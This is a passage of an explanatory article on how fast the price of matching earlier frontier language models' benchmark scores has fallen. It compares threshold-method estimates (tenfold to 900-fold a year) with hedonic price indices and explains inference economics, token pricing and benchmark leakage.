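# The falling cost and model size needed to match earlier frontier language models

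## What does it mean to match an older model at lower cost?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. The most capable ones available at a given date are called frontier models. They are expensive to run at first, but within a year or two a cheaper model, often a much smaller one, usually reaches the same scores on standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-4, a frontier model in March 2023, got 33% of the questions right on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and cost $37.50 per million tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 got 53% right at $0.12 per million tokens, according to a table of historical prices from the research group Epoch AI.

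Published estimates of how fast the price of matching an older model falls range from about 40% a year to a factor of 900 a year. Part of that range reflects real differences between tests and periods, but a good part arises because researchers use "price" and "cost" for several different quantities.

### What it costs to run a model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Anthropic's *Pricing* page for its Claude models puts a token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. A million tokens is therefore about 750,000 words, the length of seven or eight novels.

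A model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters it has. During training, the developer runs text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, and the falling prices at issue here are for inference. A developer can spread the cost of training over every later use, but each use adds its own inference cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses this difference.

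Size drives that cost in two ways. For each token, the chip performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and it also has to read the parameters out of memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, combines the two for the simplest case, a single chip handling short texts:

chip-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) / (b × B) and (2 × N) / C

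Here N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, B the number of bytes the chip can read per second, C the number of operations it can perform per second, and b the batch size, or the number of requests the chip handles at once. The first term is the time spent reading memory, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. Only the first term shrinks as the batch grows, because the chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch.

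Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes, and every token requires about 140 billion operations. A chip with enough memory to hold the model, able to read 3 trillion bytes and perform 900 trillion operations a second, would take 47 milliseconds to read the parameters and less than 0.2 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. If it served a single user, it would therefore spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. With 300 users at once, the two times would be equal, each user would still wait 47 milliseconds per token, and the cost per token would be 300 times lower. Larger batches would make every user wait longer without lowering the cost per token further. For a busy provider, cost per token therefore rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

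Market prices follow this pattern loosely. Erdil cites the hosting company Fireworks, which charged 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and 90 cents for Llama 3 70B, or four and a half times the price for almost nine times the parameters. The smaller model also ran faster, at about 400 tokens a second compared with 150, and higher speed raises the cost of each token.

All of this assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into blocks called experts, and a routing component selects a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and the rule of two operations per parameter applies only to these.

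Suppose a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model each have 400 billion parameters, but the second has only 20 billion active for each token. At two bytes per parameter, both need 800 gigabytes of memory. The dense model performs about 800 billion operations per token and the mixture-of-experts model about 40 billion, a twentieth as many. The provider's costs would fall by less than that, because it still has to pay for enough chips to hold all 400 billion parameters. In a large batch, the router also sends different tokens to different experts, so the chips still read most of the parameters. Routing and communication between chips add further costs, which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect to affect small-scale use most. A claim that one model is "smaller" than another can refer to total parameters, which determine whether it fits on a given machine,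 or to active parameters, which determine how much arithmetic it needs.

### How providers charge

Most developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. Only the developer and its chosen partners can run a closed model, but anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so any company with suitable chips can host it and compete on price. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect the price of an open-weight model to stay close to the cost of the hardware. Erdil's comparison supports this, at least for Llama 3, whose hosts appeared to charge less than twice what the chips cost to rent.

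Providers usually set separate rates for input (the text a customer sends) and output (the text the model writes). Output costs more because the model writes one token at a time, while it can process the tokens of a prompt together. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic charges the same rates for Claude Fable 5.2, a fifth less than for the previous version. OpenAI lists its small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, one-eightieth of Astra's rates.

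Cached input is a third category. When a customer resends the same long document or conversation history, the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge less. GPT-6.2 Astra's price for cached input is $0.40 per million tokens. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 that uses 50,000 input tokens at $5 per million and 15,000 output tokens at $25 per million. The input costs 25 cents and the output costs 37.5 cents, so output makes up less than a quarter of the tokens but 60% of the token bill. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache at a tenth of the usual rate, the total drops from 62.5 cents to 44.5 cents.

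To compare models, researchers combine these rates into one number, but their methods differ. *Pricing*, an earlier 2026 list from OpenAI, still showed a 2023 version of GPT-4 at $30 for input and $60 for output. Weighting input to output three to one gives $37.50, the figure in Epoch AI's table. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) also uses three-to-one weights, whereas *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) uses the plain average, which for GPT-4 would be $45. The choice affects trends as well as levels, because output has become more expensive relative to input. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the list price falls by 57% with three-to-one weights and by 47% with the plain average.

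Some buyers also pay less than list price. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, and large customers negotiate their own terms. Zhu notes that if such discounts have grown, the prices buyers actually pay have fallen faster than list prices.

### What counts as a match

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Four of them recur in research on falling costs:

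- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine.
- GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at the level of a doctoral student.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Gundlach and colleagues use a mock version of it.
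- SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source software projects. The model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

In most of this research, a newer model matches an older one if it scores at least as well on the chosen benchmark. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which any model reaches that score on a given date. The price-performance frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on both price and score, and it shows the fixed-capability price for any score.

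A match in this sense is narrow. GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25%, and GPT-4's 33% was not far above that. Because GPT-4 got most of the questions wrong, a model that also scores 33% has given only weak evidence that it matches GPT-4 on the many things GPT-4 did well. Developers can also train a model on the benchmark questions, by accident or on purpose. Appenzeller, who uses MMLU, acknowledges this weakness.

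### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Two identities connect what a customer pays to what a provider spends:

cost per task = tokens used × price per token

price per token = provider's cost per token + margin

When input, cached input and output tokens have different prices, the first identity is a sum over the three. Gundlach and colleagues use it to calculate the cost of running each model on a benchmark. The calculation matters most for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. A model priced at $4 per million tokens that uses 10,000 tokens per task costs 4 cents per task, twice as much as one priced at $10 that uses 2,000. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as a model that needs fewer tokens and fewer retries to finish a task, and therefore costs less per task, whatever the price of each token.

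The second identity shows that a fall in price does not necessarily reflect technical progress. A provider that spends 60 cents per million tokens and charges $1 can cut its price to 70 cents without any improvement in its models or chips. The margin can even be negative if a company sells below cost to win customers.

Suppose a firm uses the best available model to answer customers' questions. In the first year, the model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens per question, and the firm uses it for 100,000 questions. A year later, the new best model has the same price per token but reasons at length, using 5,000 tokens per question, and the firm uses it for 300,000 questions. By then, a small model matches the first year's best score, also using 1,000 tokens per question, but costs $1 per million tokens.

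| Quantity | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token, best model | $10 per million | $10 per million | None |
| Fixed-capability price, first year's best score | $10 per million | $1 per million | Down 90% |
| Cost per task, best model | 1 cent | 5 cents | Up fivefold |
| Total spending | $1,000 | $15,000 | Up fifteenfold |

Someone could truthfully report from this one case that AI prices stayed the same, fell by 90% or rose fivefold. If the firm had accepted the old quality, its 300,000 questions would have cost $300.

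Real data show the same divergence. GPT-4's list price was the same in 2026 as in 2023, so matching its benchmark scores became cheaper only because other models could do it at a lower price. Gundlach and colleagues find that running a frontier model through a benchmark became more expensive each year, even as achieving any given score became cheaper.

The fixed-capability price can be given per token, as in Epoch AI's table, or per question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) uses the per-question price, estimating for example that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average of 30 cents a question. Only the per-question price reflects changes in the number of tokens a model uses.

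### Converting between rates

The annual reduction factor is how many times cheaper something becomes in a year. A factor of 10 means the price falls by 90%, and a factor of 100 means it falls by 99%. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 13 a year, or 92%. The factor for a shorter period is a root of the annual factor. For a quarter it is the fourth root of 13, about 1.9, which means the cost falls by 47%. This is more than one-fourth of the annual 92% because each quarter's cut applies to a price that has already dropped.

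Economists often work in natural logarithms instead. Zhu's main estimate is that the logarithm of price falls by 0.51 a year. Prices therefore fall each year to 60% of their former level (e to the power of −0.51 is 0.60), a drop of 40%, not 51%. Another common unit is the halving time. A quantity that halves every 3.5 months halves 12 ÷ 3.5 = 3.43 times a year, so it falls by a factor of about 10.8 (2 to the power of 3.43).

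| Annual reduction factor | Fall per year | Fall per quarter | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (0.51 in logs) | 40% | 12% | 16 months |
| 10.8 | 91% | 45% | 3.5 months |
| 13 | 92% | 47% | 3.2 months |
| 900 | 99.9% | 82% | 1.2 months |

The annual rate of decline also depends on how a researcher calculates the trend. The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, from $37.50 for GPT-4 to $0.12 for Phi 4, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports a 40-fold annual fall for the same test and threshold because it fitted a line through six successively cheaper models. That line starts at $53, well above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's.

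## How fast has the price of a given benchmark score fallen?

The estimate that the price of matching GPT-4's science score fell 40-fold a year uses the same procedure as most estimates of fixed-capability prices. This procedure has produced three widely quoted estimates of the annual fall: 10-fold from Appenzeller in 2024, 9-fold to 900-fold from Epoch AI in 2025, and 13-fold from Epoch AI in 2026. Much of the difference comes from which scores each study followed and for how long.

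### The threshold method

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a benchmark and a threshold score, usually the score of a well-known model.
2. List every model that scores at least that much, with its date and price.
3. Go through the list in order of date, keeping a price only if it is lower than every earlier one.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the prices that remain.

The line has the form

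ln P(t) = a − b × t

where P is the price, t is the time in years, and a and b are the numbers that bring the line closest to the data. The annual reduction factor is e to the power of b. A constant percentage fall each year would appear as a perfectly straight line, which is why researchers work with logarithms.

For GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, six prices in Epoch AI's table remain after the third step. The lowest price for that score was $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, $15 in November 2023, $6 in late February 2024, 50 cents in early March, 13 cents in May and 12 cents in December. Claude 3 Opus also beat GPT-4's score, but the third step excludes it because it cost $30 in March 2024, when cheaper models could already reach that score. The fitted b is about 3.7, and e^3.7 is about 40.

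These prices fell unevenly. The price dropped 46-fold in under eleven weeks in the spring of 2024, then barely moved for seven months. An annual rate averages over these changes, so it is a poor guide to any particular quarter.

Two features of the method make the fall look steeper. The recorded price can never rise, because the third step discards anything more expensive, so the line would not show a developer raising its price or withdrawing a model. The starting price is also that of the first model to reach the score, when it has no rivals. However, the method makes the fall look less steep by not accounting for quality above the required score. Phi 4 scored 53%, far more than the 33% required, and a worse model might have been cheaper still if anyone had sold one.

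### Tenfold a year on an easy test

Appenzeller, writing for the venture-capital firm a16z in November 2024, applied the method to MMLU. He considered only OpenAI and Anthropic models and Meta's Llama models on outside hosting services, and took old prices from the Internet Archive. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only model that could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the cheapest model that could do so was Llama 3.2 3B, at $0.06 per million tokens. The price had fallen 1,000-fold, or 10-fold a year.

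He repeated the exercise with a score of 83, which no model had reached before GPT-4 in March 2023. The price of that score fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or 12-fold a year, so the prices of two quite different scores fell at nearly the same rate.

The result for GPT-3's level is similar when models from more developers are included. In Epoch AI's table, which covers Google, Mistral and others, the price of matching GPT-3's MMLU score falls 12-fold a year. Part of the early decline came from cuts to the price of GPT-3 itself, which had dropped from $60 to $20 by September 2022.

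Both of Appenzeller's thresholds are now outdated. A score of 42 is low on a test with four options per question, where guessing gets 25. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88 for 18 cents per million tokens in February 2025, and once a model that cheap scores near the top of a test, the test is of little use for tracking the price of more advanced capability. Appenzeller thought the price decline might slow, because some of its causes, such as storing parameters with fewer bits, might not continue at the same pace.

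### From 9-fold to 900-fold

Epoch AI extended the method to six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025). The benchmarks are MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two sets of competition mathematics problems, a set of short programming exercises called HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Each benchmark has two to five score thresholds, giving 21 price trends in all. The median trend is a fall of about 46-fold a year.

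The table below shows six of the lines, with annual factors calculated from Epoch AI's fitted prices.

| Score to match | Period | Lowest price per million tokens, start and end | Prices on the line | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU (68%) | March 2023 to October 2024 | $2.00, $0.07 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-3 on MMLU (44%) | November 2021 to October 2024 | $60.00, $0.07 | 9 | 12 |
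| GPT-4 on MMLU (86%) | March 2023 to February 2025 | $37.50, $0.18 | 5 | 16 |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond (33%) | March 2023 to December 2024 | $37.50, $0.12 | 6 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond (56%) | June 2024 to February 2025 | $6.00, $0.18 | 4 | 250 |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (53%) | May to December 2024 | $7.50, $0.12 | 4 | 900 |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of test. The price of matching the original GPT-4 fell by a factor of 16 a year on MMLU, 37 on HumanEval, 40 on GPQA Diamond and about 75 on Chatbot Arena, an almost fivefold difference between the slowest and fastest rates.

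The length of the period matters more. The GPQA Diamond lines for GPT-4 and GPT-4o both end with Phi 4, at 12 cents per million tokens. Matching GPT-4 became 312 times cheaper and matching GPT-4o only 62 times cheaper, yet GPT-4o's line has by far the higher annual rate because its fall took seven months. Calling that fall 900-fold a year assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months, to below one cent per million tokens, which nobody observed.

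A line through four points is also sensitive to small changes in scores. Phi 4 and GPT-4o both scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, to the nearest percentage point. The test has 198 questions, so one percentage point is about two questions. If Phi 4 had missed a couple more questions and fallen just short of GPT-4o, the line would have continued to DeepSeek-V3 at 48 cents in late December and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 18 cents in February 2025. The same calculation would then give a fall of roughly 150-fold a year instead of 900-fold.

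Epoch AI warned that the fastest price drops had all occurred in the most recent year and might not persist. In its table, every trend steeper than 100-fold a year starts in November 2023 or later, and no earlier trend exceeds about 75-fold a year. Prices in general may have fallen faster in 2024 than before, or the price of a given score may fall fastest just after a model first reaches it. A longer series was needed to distinguish these explanations.

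### Thirteenfold a year on harder tests

Roodman's 2026 study for Epoch AI estimates how fast the price of a given benchmark score has fallen. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, credits the study to both Emberson and Roodman. The study differs from earlier work in two main ways. Its five benchmarks cover mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess, and most were too hard for the models of 2023. It also measures cost per question instead of price per token.

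For each score and date, the study looks for the cheapest way to reach that score. Customers can often choose how long a reasoning model reasons before it answers, so the cheapest option depends on that setting as well as on the model. For example, a strong model that reasons briefly may get 75% of the questions right for less money than a weaker one that reasons at length.

On average, the cost of a given score fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. That is somewhat faster than the 5- to 10-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, and far faster than the fall in Zhu's price index, which uses a different method. In their summary of the study, Roodman and Bye report that costs fell 39% to 43% a quarter on game puzzles (7- to 10-fold a year) and 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year).

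The range is much narrower than 9 to 900, but costs fell much less steadily than the averages suggest. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. The measured rate of decline on that test would therefore have been close to zero in early 2026 but very high over the summer alone.

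Roodman and Bye's measured trend covers the three years since 2023. They use what they call coarser evidence to extend the 13-fold rate to five years, back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available. According to TechSpot, the figures for the earlier years are estimates based on other research and extrapolated trends. Appenzeller's 10-fold and Epoch AI's 12-fold figures for GPT-3's MMLU score are consistent with this longer trend, although both track the price per token on a much easier test.

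### Why the fall slows with age

The study also found that the cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time. Just after a model first reaches the score, the cost falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

At a steady 13-fold a year, the cost of a given score would fall 47-fold in 18 months and 169-fold in two years. If the rate instead declined evenly from the first of those figures to the second, the cost would fall about 140-fold in 18 months and 350-fold in two years. Most of the saving comes early, so waiting six months to buy a new capability saves much more than waiting another six months to buy an old one.

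Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium when they are the first to offer a level of performance, and that competition and better technology then bring the price down. Epoch AI's older price table suggests another possible cause. By October 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B was the cheapest model in the table for MMLU scores of 44%, 65% and 68%. It scored 75% and cost 7 cents, and no model in the table was both worse and cheaper. From then on, the price of an old score is the price of the cheapest model on sale, and it can fall no faster than that.

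The pattern helps explain the very high rates in the 2025 study, since the lines for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered only the first seven or eight months after those models came out. It does not fit GPT-4, as the price of matching that model on GPQA Diamond fell about sixfold in the first year and then 50-fold in the next ten months. GPT-4 had few competitors in 2023, which would have let OpenAI keep its premium for longer. The early years of the market may therefore be a poor guide to the period since, when several companies have usually been close to the frontier.

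### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

The study's best-known example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye estimate that this score cost an average of $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model released on January 31, 2025. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question. The cost of the full 198-question test would have dropped from about $59 to $0.08.

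Dividing the two rounded costs gives 750, while the unrounded estimates give the published figure of 725. Raising 725 to the power of 12/18 gives an annual factor of about 81, or slightly more because the interval was a little shorter than 18 months.

This is much faster than the average of 13. The fall is also about five times the 140-fold drop that the age pattern would predict for the same 18 months. The example shows how far costs can fall in a favorable case, but treating it as typical would lead a reader to expect far too large a fall over the next 18 months.

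The starting model's name and release date also don't match. Roodman and Bye call it o3, and both Tabarrok and TechSpot repeat the name, but Epoch AI's own table of model releases lists o3 under April 16, 2025. On January 31, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The exact date suggests that the example starts with o3-mini under the wrong name, though it could be o3 with the wrong date.

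The total fall is the same in both cases, but the yearly rate differs. If the starting model was o3, the cost fell 725-fold in about 15 months, or more than 190-fold a year. The overall estimate of 13-fold a year is based on many scores and five benchmarks, so a single wrong label should hardly affect it.

### Coding tasks

The price of a given score has fallen faster on two programming benchmarks. One, WeirdML, has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. For each task, a model writes code, receives the results and tries again, with up to five attempts in all. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a task. By mid-2025, Llama 3.3 70B could reach the same score for 0.14 cents a task, a 430-fold fall. Across score levels from 5% to 55%, the cost of a given score halved about every two months, or fell about 64-fold a year.

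The second benchmark, Aider Polyglot, has 225 exercises in six programming languages. Its cost records begin only a little over a year before mid-2025 and show halving times of one to two and a half months.

These ranges are wide because the estimate depends on how the line is fitted. Ordinary regression treats the dates as exact and puts all the error in the costs, which gives the slowest fall. Treating the costs as exact and putting all the error in the dates gives the fastest. On WeirdML, the first method gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or a 33-fold fall per year, and the second gives 1.7 months, or a 146-fold fall per year. On Aider Polyglot, the two methods give yearly falls of 31-fold and more than 3,000-fold.

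The two methods would give the same slope if every point lay exactly on a line, and they differ more when the data are more scattered. The ratio of the slopes equals the share of the variation in log cost that time accounts for, which is about 70% for WeirdML and 42% for Aider Polyglot. With data as scattered as Aider Polyglot's, we can conclude little from an annual factor except that costs fell quickly. Epoch AI's 2025 lines use ordinary regression, so their rates of decline are at the slow end of the range consistent with the same prices.

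The central estimate of 64-fold on WeirdML is about five times the 13-fold average in Roodman's study. The age of the cost series probably explains much of the difference. Each WeirdML series begins when a model first reached the score, and none is more than about two years old, so the data come largely from the early period when prices fall fastest, for which Roodman and Bye find rates of up to 75-fold. Prices on the coding tests also come from the summer of 2025, even for models released earlier. Hosting companies may have cut their prices for older open-weight models by then, which would make those models look cheaper at release than they were.

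More recent figures for the cost of whole tasks fall between the two. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 article from the software consultancy CatalystNeuro, uses data from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It finds that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline was speeding up.

### Comparison with other technologies

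Roodman and Bye say AI costs have fallen four times faster than the cost of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity. These multiples compare logarithmic rates. Battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, according to TechSpot. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, or 0.14 a year over those 33 years. AI costs fell 13-fold in one year, and the natural logarithm of 13 is 2.56, about 18 times the annual figure for batteries. Battery costs therefore took about 18 years to fall by the same proportion as AI costs did in one.

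| Technology | Time for a 13-fold fall in cost | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 1 year | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 years | 47% |
| Computing | 6 years | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 years | 13% |
| Electricity | 54 years | 5% |

These averages cover very different periods. The AI measurements span three years, or five with the extrapolated part, while the battery series spans 33 years and the computing series about 60. The computing data end in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973. An average over decades smooths out the few years when prices fell fastest, so a fairer test would compare AI's short record with the fastest period of similar length in each of the other technologies.

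The units also differ, because a kilowatt-hour of electricity does the same work whenever it is bought, while two models with the same score on a science exam may have very different abilities otherwise. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and for how that cost compares with other technologies, and they advise against treating their numbers as exact. But even at the 4.7-fold annual rate they find for two-year-old scores, AI costs would be falling more than twice as fast as those of DNA sequencing, the fastest of the other four technologies.

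## Why do some price indices show a much slower fall?

Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. But Zhu finds that the price of AI at constant quality fell by only about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. After 18 months, capability that initially cost $100 would cost $47 at the slower rate and about $2 at the faster one.

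Zhu's figure is a price index, the kind of statistic behind official inflation rates. The threshold method tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while a price index summarizes the prices of all models on sale. Zhu's data suggest that this difference explains only a small part of the gap.

### What a matched-model index leaves out

Products change from month to month, so comparing average prices can mislead. If shops replace a $1,000 laptop with a much better one at the same price, the average price stays the same even though computing has become cheaper. A matched-model index avoids this problem by comparing each product only with itself. For each pair of consecutive months, statisticians average the price changes of the products on sale in both, then link these averages into a chain. Statistical agencies use this method by default for software, according to Zhu.

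The method works badly when improvements come through new products. For example, a market might have three models whose capability we can measure on a single scale.

| Model | Capability | Price in month 1 | Price in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $2 | $2 |
| B | 2 | $8 | $8 |
| C | 3 | Not yet on sale | $4 |

Only A and B have a price in both months, and neither price changed, so the matched-model index shows no change. But a buyer who needed B's level of capability paid $8 in month 1 and could get C, a better model, for $4 in month 2, so the fixed-capability price halved. C joins the index in month 3, when the statistician compares its new price with its month 2 price, so the index never reflects that C undercut B.

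This matters more because developers seldom cut the prices of their older models to compete. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed the models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models, from February 2024 to October 2026. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a model was on sale. When the price of a widely used model did change, it went up as often as down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025, stayed at the same price even after it lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

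The matched-model index that Zhang and colleagues calculate from these data falls 14% a year if every model counts equally. If models are weighted by tokens sold, it rises about 11% a year, because the developers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised their low introductory prices. Zhu's matched-model index uses a different set of prices and falls about 7% a year.

### Adjusting for quality with a regression

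A hedonic index includes new models from their first month and uses regression to allow for their quality. Zhu's regression has the form

ln P = α + β × θ + δ

where P is a model's list price in a given month and θ is its capability. The price gradient, β, is the amount by which the logarithm of price rises with each extra unit of capability. The month effect, δ, is the same for every model on sale in a month, and α is a constant. If δ falls by 0.1 from one month to the next, a model of any given capability has become about 10% cheaper. The index is the series of month effects, converted back from logarithms.

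Because of the way regression works, the month effects always satisfy

change in δ = change in average ln P − β × change in average θ

In the three-model market, β is 0.55. The average logarithm of price is the same in both months, equivalent to a price of $4, while average capability rises from 1.5 to 2. The change in δ is therefore 0 − 0.55 × 0.5, or −0.28, which is a fall of 24%. For the same three models, the matched-model method shows no fall and the threshold method shows a fall of 50%. The hedonic figure is below 50% because B stays in the data at $8, even though C is better and costs half as much.

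Zhu's data resemble this example. The average list price of the models on sale did not fall, so the measured decline comes entirely from the models becoming more capable.

That makes the measure of capability crucial. No single benchmark covers every model, so Zhu combines 4,605 scores that 782 models obtained on 64 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. For each model and benchmark,

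ln(s / (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error

where s is the share of questions the model got right, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu sets a to 1 and d to 0 for GPQA Diamond, which fixes the units of the scale. Ignoring the error term, a model that gets half of that test right has a capability of 0, and one that gets 73% right has a capability of 1. On a harder benchmark with d = 1 and a = 2, the formula predicts that the first model would score 12% and the second 50%.

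Ten of the benchmarks have scores from enough older and newer models to connect the generations. Zhu fits these "anchors" first and then fits the other 54 around them, so a new test with few scores can't distort the link between old and new models.

The price gradient also changes over time. Zhu therefore runs the regression on 13 months of data at a time, keeps only the change between the last two months, then moves the window forward by a month. The price data start in February 2024, so the first change kept is from January to February 2025, and the index starts in January 2025.

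### A fall of 40% a year, all of it in 2025

The hedonic index falls by 0.51 a year in logarithms from January 2025 to July 2026, about seven times the matched-model decline over the same months. The 95% interval is 0.11 to 0.89, which corresponds to falls of 10% to 59% a year.

Half of the total fall took place in two of the 18 monthly steps. Over the seven months from January to July 2026, the index rose by a total of 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. Starting in February 2025 instead of January would lower the annual rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43. Zhu therefore treats the rate as a description of these 18 months and not as a basis for forecasts.

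The first version of the study, dated September 2026, reported a faster fall of 0.73 a year. Its data ran one month longer, to August 2026, and that month accounted for about a third of the total decline. Zhu had taken all the earlier prices from archived web pages but the August prices from live ones, and the two sources listed different sets of offers. Only nine of the 295 offers in the July data reappeared under the same label in August. When Zhu matched models across the two months regardless of label, the median price change among the 203 matches was zero. The index had fallen in August because the source changed, so the November version ends in July.

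Zhu decided to exclude August after seeing its result, and a rule fixed beforehand would have kept it. The evidence for excluding it is still strong, because a real price fall of that size should have appeared among the 203 matched models.

The November version also withdraws the first version's claim that the price per completed task had stopped falling. The calculation needs the number of tokens each model used on a set of tests, but Artificial Analysis had counted them only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. Depending on the regression window, the price per task rises by 0.31 or 0.79 a year or falls by 0.48. All three intervals include zero, so the data can't show whether the price rose or fell.

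### Why the distances between models matter

Zhu checked the ten anchors for signs that developers had trained their models on the questions. A benchmark may have leaked into training data if models from some years do better on it than their other results would predict.

Zhu planned to test for leakage by comparing models released before a benchmark's publication with those released after it. Seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, so they have no "before" group. Zhu instead compared models by year of release, which was possible for nine anchors. Six of the nine showed unexplained differences: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), ARC (school science questions), and HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense. This is weaker evidence of leakage, because models from different years differ in many other ways.

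Leaving out the six flagged benchmarks hardly changes the ranking of models. Across 496 models, the rankings with and without those benchmarks have a correlation of 0.998. But leaving them out slows the measured fall in price, by an amount that depends on how the regression handles uncertainty about each model's capability.

| Treatment of capability in the regression | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six |
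|---|---|---|
| Twenty random draws from each model's range of plausible values (Zhu's planned method) | 0.51 a year | 0.34 a year |
| A single best estimate, treated as exact | 0.89 a year | 0.38 a year |

The planned method adds random noise to each model's capability, which blurs the relation between capability and price and flattens the gradient. Treating the best estimate as exact ignores the uncertainty. A third treatment adjusts each estimate for its expected error. With this treatment, dropping the six benchmarks lowers the rate by 0.40, but under the planned method the effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right for these data. The rates range from 0.34 to 0.89, equivalent to falls of 29% to 59% a year.

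Two nearly identical rankings can give very different results if the capability scores behind them differ. In the three-model market, suppose that a revised set of tests puts A's capability at 1.9 instead of 1. The order is still A, B, C, and no price has changed. But A is now almost as capable as B and costs a quarter as much, so capability explains little of the difference in price between models. The gradient drops from 0.55 to 0.19. A new model's extra capability therefore counts for much less, and the measured fall shrinks from 24% to 6%.

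Something similar happened in Zhu's data. With all ten anchors and the best estimates of capability, the median gradient was 1.00 per standard deviation of capability, and the average model on sale improved by 1.48 standard deviations over the 18 months. Without the six benchmarks, the improvement was similar, at 1.55, but the gradient was only 0.48. Multiplying the gradient by the improvement gives a quality gain worth roughly 1.5 in logarithms with all ten anchors and 0.7 without the six benchmarks.

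The threshold method doesn't have this weakness. In the example, B's fixed-capability price halves however far A scores below B, because the method counts only models that score at least as well as B. A leaked benchmark can still distort a threshold estimate, because a cheap model can reach a score that it would not have reached on fresh questions. GPQA Diamond, the benchmark used to measure the 40-fold, 900-fold and 725-fold falls, is one of the six that Zhu flagged.

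### Other slow estimates

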